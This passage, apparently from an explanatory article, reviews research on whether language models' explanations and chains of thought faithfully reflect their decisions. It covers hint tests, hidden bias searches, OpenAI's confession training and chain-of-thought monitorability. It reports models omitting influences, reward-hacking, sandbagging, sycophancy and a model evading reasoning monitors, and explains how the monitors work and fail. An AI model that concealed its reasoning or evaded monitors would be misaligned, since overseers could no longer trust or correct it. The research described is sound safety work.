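1. The model under test receives a patient's description and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset whose description differs in one or two features, such as age or type of chest pain.
3. A second model, the predictor, receives both descriptions and the first model's answer for the original patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
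4. The first model answers for the new patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The difference between the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation is the simulatability gain. The possible gain depends on how easy the model is to predict in the first place, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

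For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 4 billion weights, the predictors were right 70.37% of the time without explanations and 81.19% with them. The normalised gain is 36.5%, which is the gain of 10.82 percentage points divided by the largest possible gain, 29.63. A value of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value would mean that they made predictions worse.

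This measure can miss a false explanation, as it does with Claude's account of its arithmetic. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict its answers to other simple sums, but so will anyone else who can add. The explanation therefore doesn't improve predictions, and the test can't show that it is false. An explanation of a medical or lending decision can also score well if it names the right considerations but misdescribes how the model combined them. The test addresses the applicant's question about what mattered, but not the engineer's question about how the model computed the decision.

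Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and each had two possible answers. Five models, four of them among the 18 tested, acted as predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, with a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

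These averages combine subjects with very different results. The normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%, so an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

Part of the gain also comes from a weakness in the predictors, which tend to predict different answers when two descriptions differ. Without explanations, the five predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of the cases where the model gave the same answer twice. With explanations, they did so in 12 to 20%. The two strongest predictors started with fewer such mistakes and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. Gemini 3 Flash predicted about as accurately without an explanation as Gemma 3 27B did with one.

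An explanation might therefore help just by giving the predictor sensible reasons to consider, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped slightly more in all five families. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. For the Gemma family, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%.

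The small difference is evidence of privileged access, since outsiders with the same question and answer could not make it up. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, some of its advantage could come from reasoning the outsiders don't see. But the Gemma models did not reason this way and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. However, the outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit in each family, so most of what makes a self-explanation useful is apparently something another capable model could have guessed from the question and answer.

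Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after seeing it. This happened in 6 to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions, although its stated principle implied that the car should continue. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

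An explanation meant to sound respectable would leave out the sex of the victims, as it would the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's shop. Across the datasets, however, such influences were not the main source of misleading explanations. When models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, their explanations misled most often if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation. A difference in race, sex or age did not raise the risk. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information, and were not hiding a social bias. This is consistent with Arcuschin and colleagues' finding about religion in loan decisions, because a model that makes little use of race to predict income has little about race to omit from its explanation.

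### Asking for the smallest change

An applicant could also ask the model what change would have led it to approve her loan. If the answer is that a debt of $300 a month instead of $500 would have been enough, someone can change the figure and resubmit the application. Researchers call such an answer a counterfactual self-explanation. It is easier to check than a list of reasons because it is a definite prediction about the model's behaviour.

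Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models with public weights, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the model first classifies a film review as positive or negative. It then has to edit the review as little as possible so that its own classification would change. Finally, it classifies the edited review. In the researchers' example, the model labels a review negative because the film was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". It rewrites the sentence to describe an engaging, enjoyable film, and then labels the new version positive. The edit has worked. The proportion of edits that work is the flip rate:

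flip rate = edits that changed the model's answer ÷ all edits

The second task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the flip rates that Kalyvas and colleagues measured when they asked for an edit without further guidance.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 80% | 65% |
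| Llama 3 | 70 | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 94% | 94% |

A model can reach a flip rate of 94% without any special knowledge of itself, because any competent reader can turn a negative review into a positive one and expect most classifiers to change their answer. Mayne and colleagues separated self-knowledge from this general competence by having one model write the edits for another, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not make that comparison. They did check that most edits stayed close to the original text, since a model could otherwise pass by replacing the whole review. Even so, a successful edit shows only that this change was enough, and a smaller or different change might also have worked. For example, an applicant who learns that the loan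 would be approved with a lower debt still doesn't know whether it would also be approved with a different religion.

How the researchers asked for an edit also mattered. In one version, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only words on that list. Human readers had marked the passages they considered decisive, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure what share of the model's changes fell within those passages. When the Qwen model with 32 billion weights edited film reviews, listing the words first raised this share from 43% to 60% but lowered the flip rate from 92% to 82%. The pattern was not the same for every model, but it shows how asking for careful reasons can make an explanation more plausible to people and less faithful to what drives the model's answer.

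### Whether larger models explain themselves better

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling of a model's size raises the flip rate by about 12 percentage points, and they call size the strongest influence on the quality of explanations. Mayne and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models they tested, scored highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8% and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, while the three GPT-5 models all scored between 32.8% and 34.7%.

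The disagreement comes mainly from the range of models tested. Kalyvas and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and most of the improvement occurred at the lower end of that range. Going from 8 to 70 billion weights is just over three doublings, so at the average of 12 points per doubling, the flip rate should have risen by about 37 points. For Llama on film reviews, it rose by less than 3. Qwen improved by 2 points or less between 32 and 72 billion weights. The average is steep because the smallest models did so poorly. Llama did, however, gain 22 points on sentence pairs between its two largest sizes.

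The small models in the other study show the same early improvement. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion weights to 35.6% at 32 billion. In Gemma 3, it rose from 17.5% at 1 billion to 36.5% at 4 billion and then stopped rising. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering above a modest level of ability. They also cite earlier studies that found positive, mixed and negative effects of size. These differences would make sense if each study covered a different part of the range.

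The two tests also require different skills. To pass the counterfactual test, a model has to follow an unusual instruction and write a convincing new text, and larger models are better at both. The simulatability test requires only that the explanation add something to what the predictor could already work out. An examiner therefore has some reason to distrust a very small model's explanations, but can't assume that the most expensive model will give the most faithful ones.

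### Unstable answers and leading requests

In their July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, and they doubt that the usual tests can show whether they are faithful. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But a language model may give different answers to the same input, so the edit may not have caused the change. The model may also react to details that a person would ignore, such as a missing comma. And asking for an explanation can influence the decision being explained. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which such requests changed the accuracy of models' answers.

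Variation in a model's answers explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, whereas the real explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness accounts for about 22 points of the shortfall for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. Better explanations could in principle have supplied the remaining 42 and 56 points.

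There is less evidence on the effect of prompt wording. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts with Qwen3-32B on three datasets and measured normalised gains of 26.3%, 27.4% and 29.9%, which are too close to distinguish reliably. Their result therefore probably does not depend on one particular wording. But three sensible prompts for a single model cannot show how it would respond to the odd punctuation or leading questions in real conversations.

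Asking for an explanation can change the decision, depending on how the experiment is set up. Mayne and colleagues had the models give the answer first in some cases and the explanation first in others. An explanation can shape the answer only if it comes first. But even when the answer comes first, it may be affected if the model has already been told to explain it. The published scores combine both orders, so they do not show how much either effect matters. Kalyvas and colleagues avoided the problem by telling the model to answer without explanation and asking for the edit only afterwards. A lender can do the same by recording the decision before anyone asks about it.

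Herrewijnen and colleagues raise another problem with artificial inputs. A model that writes the edited text itself may leave patterns in it that it later responds to, and so pass the test without having identified what mattered in the original. This could affect the flip rates that Kalyvas and colleagues report. It is less of a concern for Mayne and colleagues, who took their altered cases from real records. However, two features may change at once in real records, so a wrong prediction does not show which of them the explanation got wrong.

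Explanations still improved predictions, and a model's own explanations did so slightly more than an outsider's. But a good average is little guide to any particular explanation, and Mayne and colleagues caution that their average measure may not be enough where a single failure would be serious. In their first experiments on the subject, explanations were more helpful when the model had expressed more confidence in its answer. This might eventually help an examiner decide which explanations to check first.

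Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than as a report of the model's reasoning. A doctor could ask for the evidence for and against a diagnosis and then decide for herself. She can check the evidence against the patient's records, so it matters less whether that evidence influenced the model's answer. This is a sensible way to use a model as an adviser, but it is of little use to the loan applicant, who wants to know what the model based its decision on.

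### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Post-training encourages models to give explanations that people like, which may not be true. Developers could instead reward explanations that match the model's behaviour. But no one can write the correct explanations in advance, because two models may give the same answer for different reasons. Researchers first have to experiment on each model to find out what influences it.

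Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this one word at a time. They took short texts, such as "I hate waking up early", and had a model classify them. Then they hid each word in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell:

influence of a word = probability of the answer with the word − probability without it

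As a hypothetical example, if the model is 90% confident that the sentence is negative, but 40% confident without "hate", the influence of "hate" is 0.5. Doi and colleagues used the word with the greatest influence as the correct answer to the question of which word mattered most. They also used that word to create two other kinds of explanation, one that blanks it out and one that replaces it to reverse the classification. They then trained two versions of Tulu 2, an older model with public weights, on 50,000 of these explanations.

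The training worked in most of their experiments. Before training, the version with 7 billion weights named a word whose removal changed its classification of a tweet in 12% of cases. After training, it did so in 30%. In many texts, no single word is decisive. In a sample of 1,000 training examples, removing the most influential word changed the answer only 34% of the time, so the trained model was close to the best possible result. Training on the correct classifications alone had almost no effect on the explanations, which rules out general practice at the task as the cause of the improvement.

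A model that had learned to name the decisive word also got better at blanking it out or replacing it, although it had practised neither. A model with 13 billion weights that had learned to name decisive words in tweets improved by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news headlines. But models trained to blank out or replace words did not reliably get better at doing so in unfamiliar tasks. Some scores also fell on the training tasks themselves. On sentence pairs, for example, the larger model's success rate at reversing its own answer fell from 24% to 19%.

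In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to explanations written in ordinary sentences. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether he wants to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the model switches from "helpful" to "take credit", its explanation earns a reward only if it mentions the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation earns a reward only if it leaves the word out. The training examples were split evenly between these two cases, so a model that always or never mentioned the inserted word would be right only half the time.

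Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an inserted word changed a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned that word. The correlation was close to zero before training and rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If a model's errors are spread evenly, a correlation of 0.54 means that it correctly mentions or omits the inserted word in about 77 of 100 cases, compared with 50 by guessing. The explanations became shorter after training, especially when they omitted the inserted word, and the models did not simply copy the prompt to ensure that they mentioned it.

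In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the same models on correct yes-or-no answers to say whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models learned this about equally well. When the researchers then asked for ordinary explanations, however, the models tended to give generic ones, such as that the word had not affected the decision. Because these models could identify an influence when asked directly and still leave it out of an explanation, an examiner who suspects that religion affected a loan decision should ask about religion by name and not take its absence from a general explanation as a denial.

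The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to two sets of questions that the models had not been trained on, but mostly not to a different kind of influence. Besides neutral words, the researchers inserted opinions, such as a statement that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. Llama models trained only on neutral words reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, but training on opinions did not help with neutral words, and Qwen showed no carry-over in either direction. This is a serious limitation for auditing, because developers can only reward a model for disclosing influences they have thought to test, and auditors are often looking for one that nobody anticipated.

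The scores also need caution. Cheah and colleagues checked only once, before training, which insertions changed the models' answers. Training may have changed the models' decisions, so an explanation could be rewarded for correctly describing what an earlier version of the model would have done. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but they did not measure how much the decisions changed, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores are based on the old decisions or the new ones.

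### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misconduct, a narrower task than explaining a decision. After answering a user, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession". It then lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and points out anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only how the model learns to confess, so admitting that it cheated doesn't reduce the reward it received for the original answer.

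In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put a word count after each sentence to show that it had followed the pattern. It marked the first sentence as 12 words, but the sentence has 11. In its confession, the model reported that it had not followed the required lengths.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations, but if it broke them in 80%, that share would be less than 6%. A user therefore cannot work out from the average alone how likely the model is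 to confess after breaking an instruction.

OpenAI also tested the method with a weak judge that was easy to fool and that scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to write answers that satisfied this judge but were wrong according to a stronger one. Its confessions, however, became more accurate as training continued, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest report backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. In a later post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, OpenAI researchers compare the method to an anonymous tip line that rewards offenders for turning themselves in and still lets them keep the proceeds.

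This result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests of an experimental model, and the company calls it a proof of concept. The training used relatively little data and computing power, and OpenAI does not yet know whether the confessions would remain honest with much more training. The habit of confessing did carry over, to some extent, to kinds of misconduct that the model had not encountered in confession training. The model also still confessed when it wrote no reasoning before its answer, which suggests that the confessions were not just summaries of that reasoning.

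A confession is more useful for learning whether a model followed its instructions than why it gave a particular answer. Suppose a lender tells the model to ignore religion, but an applicant's religion affects the decision anyway. The confession will list the instruction and state whether the model complied. If the model cannot tell that religion made a difference, it can honestly report that it complied. OpenAI says that in almost all the violations missed in its experiments, the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Rewarding honesty encourages a model to disclose the violations it detects, but to find the ones it misses, the lender would have to change the applicant's religion and run the application again.

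## Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm. The "13" is already in the text when the model computes the "30", so the written step can help cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

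The first chains of thought came from ordinary chat models that users told to think step by step. Post-training had taught those models to appear helpful and harmless in everything they wrote, including their reasoning. Newer reasoning models, such as GPT-5 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, learn to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards only the final answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

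### Cutting the reasoning short

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but the answer may not depend on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by altering the reasoning. The researchers had a chat model with 175 billion weights reason through multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. In one algebra problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%.

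In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, it probably didn't need it. In the error-insertion test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake changed its answer, so it was using the written figures.

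The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got only 28% of the algebra problems right but 82 to 96% of the science questions, so reasoning was less necessary for the science questions. On most tasks, larger models also relied less on their reasoning than smaller ones, which fits the same explanation.

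Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. However, Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models solved more problems with meaningless filler, particularly after special training. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the model did not rely on information hidden in the phrasing.

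Researchers still use truncation. *LIFT* (2025) measures its effect on a continuous scale:

effect of a cut = log P(answer, given all the reasoning) − log P(answer, given the reasoning before the cut)

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with all its reasoning, but only 0.3 without the last two steps. The effect of removing them is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the effect is zero. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines inserted errors with an analysis of the model's internal states.

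If editing a model's chain of thought doesn't change its answer, that doesn't prove the model didn't use the text. A model that works out √144 in writing may also be able to answer 12 without the written step, in which case deleting the step won't change the answer. An edited chain of thought may also disrupt the answer only because it looks so unlike the model's usual text.

A large effect doesn't prove that the text is complete either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the loan application in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, it gave debt as the reason. Deleting the sentence about debt might well reverse the rejection, which would show that the sentence helped cause it. But the applicant's religion may have influenced whether the model wrote that sentence, and someone reading the reasoning wouldn't learn of that influence.

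### Why written reasoning leaves causes out

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes them as tokens and then processes those tokens. The text therefore serves as working memory, and the model must use it when a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the chain of thought, and that people can currently understand it because models learned to write from human language.

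This guarantee may not hold for simple decisions, such as one based on a few figures in a loan application, because the model may not need to write any steps. It may still write some, but they don't have to include everything that affected the decision. Even on a hard task, a harmful consideration could influence the answer through computation inside the model's layers while the text contains only harmless steps.

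Barez and colleagues add that a Transformer often works towards an answer along several routes at once, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. A written account is sequential and usually describes only one route. Sometimes readers can see from the text that the account is incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction, so anyone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer.

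### Planting a hint

To measure such omissions, researchers need to know at least one real influence on an answer. They can create one by adding a hint to a question:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without the hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a statement that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option.
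4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If a model switches 200 times and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models often chose a wrong answer because it fit the pattern, which reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, and that they explained their choices in detail without ever mentioning the pattern.

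Anthropic tested reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

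Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the option in a text hint 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified their reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with its rate. The three flagship models from late 2025 or early 2026 had rates of 84.9% (GPT-OSS-120B), 73.1% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 68.3% (Qwen3.5-27B).

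These figures do not show that models have become more open since Anthropic's study. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's, but his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the developer may have updated the model.

The choice of judge can even change which hints models seem to leave unmentioned most often. Young scored every case a second time with a keyword search, and if the search found nothing, three other language models voted. The table compares the two methods.

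| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

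The keyword search counted any mention of a hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion and then gives an independent argument for the same answer, the keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude might not. Young concludes that models are less open about social pressure than about breaking rules, but this pattern appears only in Claude's judgments. No human checked a sample to see which method was more accurate. Each model also answered each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the reasoning to report.

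By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked only for the choice of an option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. An applicant who sees only a lender's final reply still misses much of the information in the reasoning.

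Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. Any short account of a large computation leaves something out, and a chain of thought that omits the hint may still correctly describe other parts of the process. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to using the hint test as a general measure of faithfulness, but a chain of thought that omits the hint still doesn't explain why the answer changed.

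### Searching for influences nobody planted

In a real loan decision, nobody knows in advance which influences to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion with an automated search, which they also applied to hiring and university admissions. The search proceeds as follows:

1. A program sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and shows three from each group to a language model. This model suggests features that might affect decisions, without seeing any decisions.
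2. The program drops features that the tested model's reasoning already cites in more than 30% of ordinary cases.
3. For each remaining feature, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. Another model checks that nothing else important has changed. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed features.
4. The tested model decides on both versions, at first for 20 applications from each group and then for larger samples. The program drops features that are unlikely to show a clear effect.
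5. The program reports a feature if it shifts decisions in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

A search through many features will find some effects by luck, so the standard of evidence has to rise with the number of features. Suppose that strengthening a feature turns a rejection into an approval in *a* cases and an approval into a rejection in *b* cases. A simple form of the test that Arcuschin and colleagues used measures the imbalance between the two:

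z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

In an invented example with 65 changes one way and 35 the other, z is 3, which would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. That would be convincing for a single feature, but with 50 features the researchers divide the usual 5% limit by 50, so each result must have a probability below 1 in 1,000. A split of 65 to 35 fails this test, while a split of 70 to 30, with a z of 4, passes easily. The limits are even stricter in the early stages, when the samples are small.

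The search found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points that the models' reasoning didn't mention. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found influences that similar earlier studies had not looked for. Google's two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was formal in tone or suggested good English. QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

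Of the 30 features the search had reported for other models, it reported only 3 for Grok 4.1 Fast. It dropped 17 because their effect on Grok's decisions was not statistically significant, and 10 because Grok's reasoning mentioned them. Grok mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, it often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The search counts such a dismissal as a mention and drops the feature, even if the feature affected the decision, so its results don't show whether the background was in fact irrelevant.

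Arcuschin and colleagues first tested the method by instructing a Gemma model to favour or penalise 20 features, either secretly or while saying so in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, all in the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. When they repeated the loan search five times on another Gemma model, it found a gender effect every time, an effect of English proficiency four times, and no contradictory effects. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 responses by hand, and their labels matched those of the model that classified whether the reasoning cited a feature in 84% of cases. The model tended to mark features as cited when the researchers did not, which makes the search more likely to miss a bias than to report a false one.

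Other sources of error remain. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the consistent pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single result. A changed name may suggest something besides gender or ethnicity. The search also cannot find a feature that the language model did not propose.

Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it mention what influenced its answer. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. Yet when Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a similar model without such training, they found the same number of unmentioned biases in both models' loan decisions. The results may differ because the two comparisons used different models, but also because a planted hint is much more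 conspicuous than a detail in a loan application.

### Explanation or evidence

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation without checking that its steps are sound, affect the answer and include all the relevant causes. They estimate that, in a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, 244 still presented them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor who relies on a chain of thought to explain a diagnosis may not notice that the model based it on an irrelevant pattern in the data.

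Korbak and colleagues make a more limited case for reading the text. They want automated monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour, which doesn't require the text to be complete. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor can act on that even if the text omits other things. A chain of thought with no such signs is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the model may have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down. The two positions are compatible, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

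OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. Monitorability resembles the simulatability of explanations given after the answer, but the monitor is usually checking for a specific property. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a long multiplication to show how monitorability differs from faithfulness. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is then incomplete, but a monitor that knows that fact can still follow it.

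OpenAI built 13 tests of three kinds. Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. Outcome tests check whether it can predict a measurable result, such as cheating on a programming task. In its basic form, the score combines two rates:

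score = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that accuses everybody scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only a model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. On one test of sycophancy, a monitor could seldom tell from the reasoning that a model was trying to please the user. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the company warns that they may be unrealistic or that models may recognise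 them as tests.

The researchers also found it helpful to ask a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. The new reasoning that the model wrote before replying helped the monitor more than the reply itself, so an examiner who has access to that reasoning should read it too. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

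Chance can distort these measurements. Guan and colleagues found this when a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, but the test counted some ordinary mistakes as deliberate, and the monitor found no intention to fail in the reasoning. The researchers now collect 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without it, use 60% of them to decide whether the intervention had an effect, and calculate the score from the rest. With this correction, too few valid cases remained in the late stages to report a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same procedure to compare the new model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, and finds them equally monitorable on the process tests and on one test of cheating.

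Good results for current models may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning could cause models' reasoning to drift away from readable language. Rewarding models for making their reasoning look acceptable could hide a problem without fixing it, and new designs could let models reason more without text. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new flagship model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though this finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so.

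Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were most concerned about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

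## Whether a model can observe its own internal states

A language model will usually answer when someone asks what it is thinking about. As with its reasons for a decision, conversation alone cannot show whether the answer reports an internal state or is a good guess. Even a true answer is little evidence that the model observed itself. A model that calls itself a neural network trained on text is right, but it probably learned to say so in training, just as it learned that Paris is in France.

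*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report of an internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written. Finally, the model must register the state in some way before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate the units for "love" and the model says "I am thinking about love", the report may not meet this last condition, because the stimulation could have produced the word directly.

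An examiner has to know the model's actual internal state to check a report against these conditions. Lindsey therefore put a known state into the model.

### Planting a thought

His method, concept injection, has five steps:

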